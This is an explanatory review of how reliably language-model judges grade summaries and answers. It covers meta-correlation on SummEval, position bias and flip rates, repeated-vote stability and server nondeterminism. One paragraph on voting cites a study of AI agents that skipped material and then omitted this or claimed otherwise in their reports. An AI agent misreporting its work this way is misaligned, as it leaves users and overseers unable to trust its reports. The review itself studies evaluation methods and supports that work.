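For GPT-4 on relevance, agreement falls at every step down the table, and M over all 12 systems is −0.96 (Spearman). M is also strongly negative for ChatGPT on consistency (−0.81) and for both models on fluency (−0.75 for ChatGPT and −0.84 for GPT-4). For ChatGPT on coherence, M is −0.04, so its agreement there did not depend on quality. Shen and colleagues read a strongly negative M as a sign that the judge does not hold all systems to the same standard.

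### When good summaries all score near 5

A correlation depends on how much the texts differ as well as on how large the judge's errors are. If nearly every summary deserves a 5, a judge has almost nothing to rank, and small errors swamp the differences that remain. Suppose that the experts' scores are exactly right and that the judge's score is the true quality plus a random error. The correlation between the two is then

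r = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

where σ_q is the spread (standard deviation) of quality and σ_e is the spread of the judge's errors. Take a weak system whose summaries vary a lot, with a quality spread of 1, and a judge with an error spread of 1. The correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Now take a good system whose summaries are nearly all excellent, with a quality spread of 0.3. The judge's errors are the same size as before, but the correlation is 0.3/√1.09, or about 0.29.

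Errors in the human scores make the drop steeper. If the experts' scores also have a random error with a spread of 0.3, the two correlations become 0.68 and 0.20. A judge whose accuracy never changed would therefore get a strongly negative M on a set of systems ranging from weak to strong.

This fits the consistency scores well, since most systems average close to 5. The clearest case is a system called Unified-ext-abs, whose summaries the experts scored at 4.96 on average. GPT-4 gave all 100 of them a 5, which nearly matches the experts. But a correlation can't be computed when one set of scores doesn't vary, so GPT-4 has no P for this system, and its meta-correlation for consistency is calculated from 11 systems.

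ChatGPT's average scores also do not suggest that it was worse at grading strong systems. Its average consistency scores were 0.09 to 0.17 below the experts' for BART, T5 and Pegasus, but 0.74 and 0.91 below for the two weakest systems. This comparison is incomplete because errors on individual summaries can cancel out in an average, but it points in the opposite direction from the meta-correlation.

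The objection is older than LLM judges. In 2019 Maxime Peyrard reported that automatic metrics disagree with one another about high-scoring summaries. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, repeated the experiment and split each document's summaries into a bottom, middle and top third. On one collection, BERTScore and ROUGE-2 agreed at a Kendall's τ of 0.66 over the whole range, but at 0.24, 0.38 and 0.33 within the three thirds. Agreement was low in any narrow range, whether the summaries were good or bad. Their study compared metrics with each other and not with people, but the same arithmetic applies to agreement between metrics and people.

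This problem also affects evaluations today. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), an LLM judge and 16 human experts all gave scores near the ceiling, which left little variation to compare their rankings. The judge was within one point of the experts' average in most cases, but close agreement is easy when almost everything gets a high score.

Shen and colleagues' warning holds up better for relevance. The experts' averages run only from 3.15 to 4.26, so even the best systems were well below the maximum of 5, but GPT-4 gave T5, BART and Pegasus averages of 4.95 to 4.97. If it scored in whole numbers, an average of 4.96 means that at most four summaries in 100 got less than a 5. GPT-4's scores therefore barely reflected the room for improvement that the experts found in these systems. That is a real weakness of the judge, although the cause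 may be leniency rather than an inability to see the differences. A more demanding rubric, or the probability-weighted scores of G-Eval, might recover some of those differences. Pairwise judging also avoids the bunching of scores near 5, but ChatGPT used it to pick the right system on relevance in only 4 of the 11 close pairs.

### What ROUGE and 12 systems can settle

Shen and colleagues partly answered this objection. If bunched scores caused the decline, it should appear for every metric, yet none of the ROUGE variants had a significantly negative meta-correlation. The researchers suggested that neural models have biases that simple word counting does not.

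The comparison with ROUGE is weaker than it looks. For consistency, all three ROUGE variants also have negative meta-correlations, from −0.26 to −0.51 (Spearman). With only 12 systems, a value must be beyond about −0.59 to be significant, and −0.51 can hardly be distinguished from ChatGPT's −0.81. ROUGE-1's overall correlation with the experts' consistency scores was only 0.155, which left it little room to fall. Each P comes from 100 summaries, so it has a sampling error of about 0.1, enough to hide most of the decline that bunching would cause.

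The BARTScore results give Shen and colleagues better support. The basic version of BARTScore has a meta-correlation of −0.92 on coherence, where the experts' averages are well spread out, and its scores have no five-point ceiling. Scores bunching near 5 therefore don't readily explain this value, so at least one neural metric probably gets worse at telling good summaries apart.

The small number of systems also makes the judges' own correlations less certain. A rough 95% interval for ChatGPT's −0.81 runs from −0.94 to −0.44, so the relationship is probably real, but its strength is uncertain. It also depends heavily on the three weakest systems, whose consistency averages are 3.27, 3.40 and 4.25. Without them, the printed figures give a correlation of roughly −0.5, which can't be distinguished from zero with only nine systems. GPT-4's −0.96 on relevance is much more certain, because agreement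 declines fairly steadily across the whole range of systems.

Repeating the test with other prompts and another model didn't show which explanation is right. Three alternative prompts for ChatGPT gave meta-correlations between −0.55 and −0.75 on consistency, and the largest Llama 2 model gave −0.81. But every run used the same summaries and expert scores, so bunching would affect them all in the same way. Distinguishing the two explanations would require either the size of the judge's errors on each system, alongside the spread of the human scores, or a comparison of weak and strong systems whose scores are equally spread out.

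Whatever its cause, the low correlation is a problem for a developer choosing between two good summaries, because a judge whose scores barely follow the experts' on BART's output cannot reliably pick BART's best summary. But the meta-correlation alone does not show that the judge's errors grow as systems improve, or that it will rank better systems wrongly.

### Agreement between two methods as a warning signal

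Shen and colleagues proposed a check for developers who use LLM judges anyway. The developer scores a system's summaries with both reason-then-score and multiple choice, then calculates the correlation between the two sets of scores, Rᵢ. If Rᵢ is low, the developer asks people to rate the summaries. The check needs no human labels, so a developer can run it on a new system straight away.

They checked whether systems with a high R also had a high P, meaning closer agreement with the experts. On consistency, R correlated with P at 0.69 for both scoring methods. R predicted P for only one method on fluency (reason-then-score, 0.73) and on coherence (multiple choice, 0.66). On relevance it predicted P for neither method, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.09. They did not recommend a threshold for R, and noted that the right one may vary between datasets.

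The relevance scores show how the signal can fail. The two methods agreed with each other at 0.45 to 0.59 on every system, but reason-then-score's agreement with the experts ranged from 0.20 to 0.52. Both methods use the same model, so they can share a mistake that comparing their scores would not reveal. Using two different models does not remove the problem. Tiwari's two small judges correlated with each other at 0.53, well above either judge's correlation with human raters.

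Bunched scores can also trigger the check unnecessarily. On consistency, the two methods gave T5 averages of 4.84 and 4.87, close to the experts' 4.93, but R was −0.02 because the scores varied so little. The check would send these summaries to human raters even though both methods had scored the system about right. Some of the check's success on consistency may come from the same effect, since a narrow range of quality lowers both R and P. It is reasonable to look at the scores when R is low, but a high R is poor evidence that they are correct.

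### Later tests

LLM judges have kept their advantage over ROUGE. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 automatic metrics and several LLM judges on seven datasets, from short news stories to long scientific, government and legal documents. Word-overlap metrics correlated weakly or even negatively with human ratings, while the LLM judges matched those ratings substantially better, especially on language quality.

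Agreement on SummEval has also improved as open models have grown. Narayanan tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, and the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model (0.5B parameters) to 0.55 for the 32B model. GPT-4's Pearson correlations in the 2023 study average 0.53, though on a slightly different set of systems.

It is harder to say how well judges grade better summaries. *References Matter* (2025) found that reference-based metrics such as ROUGE and BERTScore correlated less well with human ratings on summaries by four LLMs than on SummEval's older summaries. The LLM summaries covered 12 genres rather than news alone, and their average human ratings for coherence all fell between 4.42 and 4.75. The change in material and the narrow range of ratings could both have contributed to the lower correlation.

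In Min, Lee and colleagues' *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025), four judges graded English summaries, mostly written by LLMs. Their scores correlated with human labels at 0.55 to 0.74, which looks better than the 2023 results. However, one of the eight summarizers, mT5, scored 12% for factual accuracy while the others scored 78% to 89%, and including such a weak system widens the range of scores and raises the correlation. The human annotators also saw arguments and a provisional verdict from a language model before they labelled each sentence for accuracy, which may have brought their labels closer to the judges' scores.

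The closest follow-up to the 2023 study appeared in October 2026. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, asked whether judges and people find the same summaries difficult to rate. They had 17 open models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters score all 1,600 SummEval summaries, and fitted a many-facet Rasch model, a tool from educational testing, to the judges' scores and to the human scores separately. The model treats each rating as the result of four influences:

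log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θᵢ − ρᵣ − δ_d − τ_c

Here θᵢ is the quality of summary i, ρᵣ is the strictness of rater r, δ_d is how hard it is to score well on criterion d, and τ_c is how hard it is to move from score c to the next one up. The fitted model predicts every rating. Cong and colleagues call the average distance between the actual and predicted ratings "residual hardness". For example, if the model predicts 4.2 from each of three equally strict raters and they give 5, 4 and 2, the distances are 0.8, 0.2 and 2.2, and the residual hardness is 1.07.

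The two groups agreed moderately on quality, with a Spearman correlation of 0.37, but hardly at all on which ratings were hard (0.09). The correlation for quality is low partly because the human group included SummEval's five crowd workers. Narayanan found that which system wrote a summary explained only about 1% of the variance in the crowd workers' scores, no more than chance would produce. When the comparison included only the experts and the seven judges with at least 7 billion parameters, agreement on quality rose to 0.69, while agreement on hardness stayed at 0.09.

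Cong and colleagues called a rating hard if its hardness was above the median for its group. The LLM judges and people differed most on consistency, where 74.7% of ratings were hard for the judges and 50.8% for people. On coherence, 34.8% were hard for the judges and 57.3% for people. The researchers suggest that checking claims against an article is particularly hard for a language model, whereas people apply more varied standards to coherence.

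Some of the consistency ratings that their measure counts as hard may be cases that judges got right. The model gives each summary a single quality for all four criteria, but a well-written summary with a false claim deserves a high score for fluency and a low one for consistency. Judges who all gave exactly those scores would agree perfectly but still be far from the model's prediction. Cong and colleagues found that hardness was closely associated with disagreement among the human raters, but much less closely with disagreement among the judges, which is compatible with this explanation. GPT-4 in 2023 and Narayanan's 32B judge also matched the experts better on consistency than on the other criteria, which would be odd if they found consistency the hardest.

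How hard a rating is can still help decide where to direct human effort. A simple classifier using features such as wording, length and number of digits could partly predict which ratings would be easy for people but hard for LLM judges. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is too low to sort individual cases with confidence.

None of these studies repeats Shen and colleagues' calculation with a leading judge of 2025 or 2026, and a search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no meta-correlation for such a judge. SummEval's ratings are public, so repeating the calculation would take little effort. But its 12 abstractive systems are too few and too old to show how a current judge handles current summaries. Researchers would need expert ratings of many newer systems, on a scale that can distinguish the good ones from each other.

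## How much does the order of the answers change the verdict?

A pairwise judge may pick a different winner when the same two answers are swapped. Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that most of the judges they tried favoured the first answer. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared two chatbots and found that, with one judge, one of the chatbots lost almost every comparison when its answers came first and won most when they came second. The best judges of 2026 change their verdicts much less often, but even a judge with no overall preference for either position can reverse many individual verdicts.

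### Eighty questions in both orders

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT as judges on 80 questions from the Vicuna benchmark, which covers nine categories including common sense, coding and mathematics. The judges compared answers from Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot, with those from ChatGPT and from a weaker open model, Alpaca-13B. For each question, the judge read two answers and scored each from 1 to 10, and the answer with the higher score won. The prompt told the judge not to let the order of the answers affect its judgment. The researchers ran every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

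| Judge | Vicuna-13B's opponent | Vicuna's wins in first place | Vicuna's wins in second place | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

With ChatGPT as judge, Vicuna beat ChatGPT on 2 of the 80 questions when its answers came first and on 66 when they came second. Choosing the order was therefore enough to make Vicuna look better or worse. GPT-4 as judge leaned the other way, towards the first answer.

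The conflict rate in the last column is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after the swap:

Conflict rate = (1/N) Σ 1[vᵢ ≠ vᵢ′]

Here vᵢ is the verdict on pair i in one order (the first model's answer wins, ties or loses), vᵢ′ is the verdict with the order swapped, and the bracket is 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match. Later papers call this the flip rate, although some count only full reversals, not changes between a win and a tie.

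The conflict rate can be measured without human labels, and it sets an upper limit on a judge's accuracy. At most one of two conflicting verdicts is right, so accuracy over both orders cannot exceed 1 − c/2, where c is the conflict rate. ChatGPT's conflict rate was 82.5%, so it could be right at most 59% of the time.

### Why close pairs flip

Suppose a judge would score answer A d points higher than answer B if position had no effect, but it adds b points to whichever answer comes first. A's lead is then d + b when A comes first and d − b when A comes second. Swapping the order flips the verdict if these have opposite signs, which happens when d is smaller than b in absolute value. For example, if the bonus is 1 point, swapping the order flips the verdict when d is 0.3 but not when it is 3.

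GPT-4's results suggest that order matters more when the two answers are close in quality. Swapping the order changed its verdict on 37 pairs when it compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, but on only 4 when it compared Vicuna with Alpaca, whose answers were much worse. Wang and colleagues also grouped the pairs by the gap between the two answers' scores. Order had a large effect when the gap was 1 point or less, and GPT-4's verdicts were fairly stable when it was 3 or more. The human annotators gave no scores, so the gap presumably comes from the judge's own scores. If so, part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a small change in scores can reverse a small gap but not a large one.

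Pairs that are close in quality may still differ in wording. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, with each summary adjusted to about a tenth of its article's length. Summaries in pairs whose verdict flipped when the order changed were barely more similar to each other than those in other pairs (0.876 against 0.868 on a common measure of text similarity). A developer therefore can't find the pairs likely to flip by looking for similar texts.

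### Three remedies

The original prompt had the model give the two scores before the explanation. A language model writes its reply from left to right, so it could not base the scores on reasons it had not yet written. Wang and colleagues changed the prompt so that the model wrote the explanation, which they call evidence, before the scores. They also sampled several replies and averaged the scores.

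Their second remedy was to collect k replies in each order and average all 2k scores for each answer:

final score = (1/2k) Σ (Sᵢ + Sᵢ′)

where Sᵢ is a score the answer received in first place and Sᵢ′ is one it received in second place. The third was to send the most doubtful pairs to people. To find them, the researchers turned each reply into a win, tie or loss and calculated the entropy of the 2k results:

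H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of replies giving each result. Entropy is zero if every reply agrees and highest if the three results are equally common. Take an invented pair with three replies in each order:

| Reply | Answer in first place | A's score | B's score | Result for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9 | 7 | Win |
| 2 | A | 8 | 7 | Win |
| 3 | A | 8 | 7 | Win |
| 4 | B | 7 | 8 | Loss |
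| 5 | B | 7 | 8 | Loss |
| 6 | B | 8 | 8 | Tie |

A leads by 1.33 points on average when it comes first and trails by 0.67 when it comes second. Over all six replies, A averages 7.83 and B 7.50, so A wins by 0.33. In the earlier model, d is 0.33 and b is 1. The results are three wins, two losses and a tie, which gives an entropy of 1.01 in natural logarithms, out of a maximum of 1.10. This pair would therefore be near the top of the list for human review.

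### How much the remedies helped

Three of the researchers labelled the 80 comparisons between Vicuna and ChatGPT, and their majority vote was treated as the correct answer. The table shows the share of questions on which each method matched that vote.

| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Scores first, one reply | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| Evidence first, one reply | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Evidence first, three replies in one order | 58.7% | 53.2% |
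| Evidence first, six replies in one order | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Evidence first, three replies in each order | 62.5% | 58.7% |
| The same, with people deciding 20% of cases | 73.8% | 71.3% |

The two automatic remedies together raised GPT-4's accuracy by 9.8 points, but most of that gain came from asking for evidence first and taking more replies. Balancing the order added little by itself. Splitting six replies between the two orders, instead of using one order for all six, gained GPT-4 1.6 points, or about one question out of 80. ChatGPT, which favored one position more strongly, gained 3.1 points. Asking for evidence and taking more replies, without balancing, also reduced ChatGPT's conflict rate from 82.5% to 35.0%.

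The annotators matched the answer key on 71.7% of questions on average and GPT-4 matched it on 62.5%, but these scores aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included that annotator's own label. Three people who picked win, tie or loss at random would each match such a key about 63% of the time, if a three-way split is settled by taking one of the three labels. A random judge without a vote would match it 33% of the time. The annotators' scores also imply that any two of them agreed on between 43% and 58% of the questions, depending on how often all three disagreed. GPT-4 had no vote in the key, so its 62.5% may have been close to what a fourth person would have scored.

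The 73.8% figure has a similar problem. People decided the 16 most doubtful questions by the same majority vote that served as the answer key, so those 16 were right by definition. The total rose from 50 correct to 59, which implies that GPT-4 alone had been right on 7 of the 16 (44%) and on 43 of the other 64 (67%). So entropy did pick out harder questions. Sending people 16 questions chosen at random would have added about six correct answers instead of nine.

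### What averaging can correct

Averaging over both orders removes b, the bonus an answer gets for its position, and leaves d, the judge's estimate of the difference between the two answers. The verdict no longer depends on order, but the judge is no better at telling the answers apart. If it puts the worse answer ahead by 0.33, averaging makes it choose that answer every time instead of half the time.

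A developer who runs both orders can combine the verdicts instead of the scores, treating opposite verdicts as a tie. If each tie counts as half right, this doesn't raise the judge's average accuracy. Suppose a judge changes its verdict with the order on 40% of pairs and is right on 65% of the rest. With one order chosen at random, it is right on 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 59% of pairs on average. Running both orders also gives 59%, but takes twice as many judge calls.

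*Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open judges on 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. The judges flipped, meaning that their verdict changed when the answers were swapped, on 31.5% to 50.4% of the pairs. Their first verdict was right on 60% to 69% of the pairs that did not flip, but on only 47% to 51% of those that did. A flip is therefore a good warning that the judge can't tell which answer is correct, but it doesn't reveal the correct one. Random variation does not explain these flips, because repeating the same order changed none of 100 verdicts, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47 of them.

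Averaging over both orders also doesn't remove a judge's preference for longer answers. In an experiment in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a majority vote over both orders left accuracy at 0.61, while a statistical correction for length raised it to 0.85.

Balancing is still worth doing when a developer compares two systems, because otherwise one system may benefit from its position on every question. Choosing the order at random for each question would also spread that benefit between the systems, with half as many judgments. But this would make only the overall win rate fair. Many individual verdicts would still depend on which order was chosen, which matters if the developer wants to use them one by one.

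### Small averages and frequent flips in 2026

Norman and colleagues had each judge compare every pair of answers in both orders, then measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer shown first. On MT-Bench, bias across the 21 judges ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Larger and newer models generally had less bias, but GPT-5.4 (0.083) and DeepSeek V3.2 (0.094) had more than the much older GPT-4o-mini (0.047).

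The researchers also measured flip rates for 17 of the judges. The table gives both figures for six of them.

| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
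| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Minimax M2.7 has about a tenth of Qwen's position bias on MT-Bench but flips nearly as often. This can happen because flips in opposite directions cancel in the average. For example, a judge might see 100 pairs in both orders and pick the same answer both times on 80 pairs, the answer shown first both times on 10, and the answer shown second both times on the other 10. The answer shown first then wins 100 of the 200 verdicts, so position bias is zero even though 20 pairs flipped. If all 20 flips had favoured the answer shown first, it would have won 120 verdicts and the bias would be 0.10. Some of Minimax's flips may be random, since its verdicts also varied more than most judges' when it judged the same order again.

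The bias figures are more useful as a rough ranking than as exact shares. If every verdict named a winner, position bias could not exceed half of the flip rate, but Qwen's position bias of 0.192 is larger than its entire flip rate. The two numbers come from separate runs, and ties may explain some of the discrepancy, because each tie lowers the first answer's share of wins without showing a preference for either position.

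*BayesJudge*, a 2026 study of judges on SummEval, counts preferences for the first and second positions separately. In 142 order-dependent cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose whichever answer came first in both orders 38 times, chose whichever came second 68 times, and followed neither pattern 36 times. Its estimated overall bias was close to zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases and chose whichever answer came second in 794 of them, but whichever came first in only one. Norman and colleagues had found a modest bias of 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench, so a figure from one task and prompt may not predict a judge's bias on another.

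The change in flip rates from MT-Bench to JudgeBench is consistent with judges flipping more often when they see less difference between the answers. Llama 3.3 70B, which gets only 66% of JudgeBench right, flipped on 7.7% of pairs on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 96% right, and its flip rate fell. A judge sees a large difference between two answers if it can work out which is correct, and otherwise has little besides position to go on.

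Flips are also common where no answer is objectively correct. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising inside chatbot answers, eight judges changed their verdicts on 31.4% of comparisons on average, and the most stable judge changed 24.4%. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), ten judges of research proposals gave consistent verdicts on 70.6% to 92.5% of comparisons, while the older GPT-4o did so on 45.0%. These tasks are closer than JudgeBench to what developers often want from a judge, so the best models' low flip rates on JudgeBench probably understate how often they would flip in such uses.

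An easy way to find likely flips is to check the judge's confidence. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge called JEV that returns a probability for each verdict. JEV flipped on 95 of 1,850 pairs, and its confidence was 0.9 or higher in only 3 of those cases. GPT-6 Astra was the most stable judge in the paper's comparison.

### Scale and longer reasoning

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, studied how size and reasoning affect position bias in models with 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. They put the correct option of every multiple-choice question in the same position, first A, then B, C and D, and measured how much accuracy changed. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions, averaged over four ways of prompting, was 20.7 percentage points for the smallest model and 4.4 for GPT-5.2. Asking the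 models to think step by step reduced the gap for most of them, from 8.1 points to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy varied even less across positions in its thinking mode, which writes out long reasoning before answering. The improvement was less dependable in other languages. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

The models answered questions with one correct answer among four options and did not judge pairs of texts, so the results may not apply well to two good answers of nearly equal quality. Norman and colleagues turned reasoning off or limited it, so their figures can't resolve this question either.

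More direct evidence comes from *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which compared small Qwen 3 models as judges with and without thinking. Without thinking, the 4B model gave the same verdict after the answers were swapped 83.4% of the time. Thinking raised this to 91.3%, roughly halving the flips. The gain was largest on reasoning questions (76.4% to 96.4%) and small on safety questions (88.9% to 93.4%), and there was no gain on easy chat questions.

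Written reasoning does not always make a judge more consistent when the order of the answers changes. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judging without it always reduced the mean squared difference between judgments in the two orders, even when the mean absolute difference grew. Squaring gives more weight to large differences, so the judges had fewer extreme changes when they answered directly. One possible reason is that reasoning leads the judge to a firm conclusion, and its score then doesn't reflect any doubt. Reasoning probably reduces flips when it helps the judge find a real difference between the answers, and may do little when there isn't one.

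### The prompt can decide which place wins

Whether a judge favours the first or second answer can depend on the layout of the prompt as well as on the judge. Zarei and colleagues had judges choose between two summaries, showing each pair in both orders and placing the article either before or after the summaries. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second on 1%. With the article last, it chose the first in both orders on 7% and the second on 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

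Letting the judge call two summaries equal increased, on its own, the number of changed verdicts in six of the eight combinations, partly because judges said "equal" in one order and named a winner in the other. It worked better to have the judge first write an analysis of both summaries on each criterion and then compare them with "equal" as an option. Compared with judging each criterion without the written analysis or the "equal" option, this cut order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65%. Much of the improvement came from judges declining to choose. They called the summaries equal in both orders in 51% to 67% of cases, and named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. Zarei and colleagues collected no human ratings, so we don't know whether people would also have found those summaries equal.

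Pointwise judging scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers has no effect, but the order of the options in the rubric can affect the score. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated the descriptions of the five score levels so that every score appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B preferred the first. Where several answers competed for the top score, reordering the levels changed the winner on 15% to 41% of prompts.

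Averaging over different orders brought scores closer to human ratings mainly for the judges with a strong bias. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, averaging over three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten.

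## Does a judge give the same verdict twice?

A judge can change its verdict even when the prompt stays the same. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), the strongest judges changed 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated a request at temperature zero or added a random string to it. Smaller judges change more often, especially on close comparisons. Some of the variation comes from random sampling and some from the servers that run the model. Verdicts also shift when a developer rewords the prompt, changes the grading scale or moves to a newer judge.

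### Random sampling

A language model gives every possible next word a probability and, at normal temperature settings, picks one at random according to those probabilities. Running the same prompt twice can therefore produce different reasons and different verdicts.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models judge the same texts three times and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well each model agreed with itself. The texts came from MT-Bench and from SummaC, a benchmark that asks whether a summary is consistent with its article. The last three columns give accuracy on SummaC against human labels, with consistent and inconsistent summaries weighted equally as groups.

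| Judge | Self-agreement, SummaC | Self-agreement, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.326 | 0.265 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.628 | 0.507 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.788 | 0.563 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Qwen3 was the most stable, but it gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of comparisons. If the other comparisons split two to one, two runs agreed about 74% of the time on average.

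Switching sampling off makes the model take the most probable word every time. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this makes a judge more repeatable but less accurate. Their evidence for the loss of accuracy is weak, because the drop was only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the usual variation between single runs. The majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, which is a more convincing difference.

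### How many votes a stable verdict needs

*The Coin Flip Judge* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, as judges. Each model compared two good answers to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task differed from its most common verdict. The paper calls this the flip rate, but two runs give different verdicts more often than that. If there are two possible verdicts and 20% of votes differ from the most common one, two runs give different verdicts 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

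A single vote matched the 50-vote verdict 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took about 3 votes on average, and reaching 95% took 11, but the number varied widely between tasks. For the 14 most stable tasks, 3 votes were enough to reach 95%. The other 15 tasks needed 15 votes to reach 90% and did not reach 95% even with 50.

Majority voting needs few repeated votes to give a stable verdict when the judge is already consistent, but many when its votes are nearly evenly split. If 20% of a judge's votes differ from its usual verdict, the majority of 3 votes matches that verdict 90% of the time, and the majority of 11 matches it 99% of the time. If 40% differ, the majority of 11 matches it only 75% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 65 votes.

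The figure of 11 votes comes from two small judges and 29 tasks with deliberately close answers, so it should not serve as a general rule. Yagubyan also randomized the order of the answers between votes, so position bias may account for some of the disagreement between the votes.

Strong judges need fewer votes on narrower questions. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) studied 774 cases in which an agent had not examined all the material it was supposed to. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the agent admitted this in its report, left it out or claimed otherwise. It gave the same verdict in all eight repeats for 705 cases (91.1%), and a single verdict matched the most common verdict for that case 97.7% of the time.

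### Why more votes may not make a judge more accurate

Voting recovers the verdict a judge usually gives, which may be wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared the majority verdict with the correct one on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. The smallest judge in the study, Qwen3-1.7B, got 46.3% right with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a total gain of about eight pairs.

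More votes help only if the judge makes different mistakes on different runs. Yang and colleagues measured this with the correlation between errors, ρ. If ρ is 1, the judge is either right on every vote for a given pair or wrong on every vote. On LLMBar, ρ was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges.

To predict how much voting would help, they assumed that each pair has its own probability q that the judge gets it right. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, whose shape depends on the judge's overall accuracy p and on ρ:

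q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

When ρ is high, most values of q are close to 0 or 1. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, three independent votes would raise accuracy to 78.4%. With ρ at 0.7, the formula gives 70.4%, and with ρ at 0.95 it gives 70.0%. The formula's predictions were within two points of the accuracy Yang and colleagues observed, while predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by eight or nine.

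Haldar and Hockenmaier found larger gains from voting because their judges changed their verdicts more between runs, which left more random error for a majority to remove. A developer can estimate the benefit by running the judge several times on a small sample that already has human labels. If the judge makes the same mistakes each time, more votes waste money. A developer can also use several different judges, but their errors can also be correlated.

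### Identical requests at temperature zero

A model's replies to the same prompt often differ even when the temperature is set to zero, which should make them identical. At that setting, Yagubyan's judges still departed from their own usual verdict on 2.8% and 7.9% of votes, although the changing order of the answers may have contributed. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by the company Thinking Machines Lab, traces such variation to the way servers share their hardware.

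A server processes requests from many users together in a batch whose size depends on how busy the server is. The programs that do the arithmetic may add up numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order affects the result. For example, 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number.

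The resulting differences in a model's probabilities are usually tiny. But when two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. Each later word depends on the ones before it, so the reply can then end in a different verdict.

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent a judge 100 requests, each asking it to rank ten solutions to an arithmetic problem, and sent exact copies at least 24 hours later. Only 78% of the rankings matched, below the 99% they had set as a requirement before the test.

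Waiting a day made little difference in a two-day follow-up, where rankings matched 80.5% of the time between rounds on the same day and 80.0% between rounds on different days. Across four providers, the match rate ranged from 74% to 88%. The version information the providers returned did not help predict stability. DeepSeek reported an unchanged system throughout, yet only 88% of its rankings matched.

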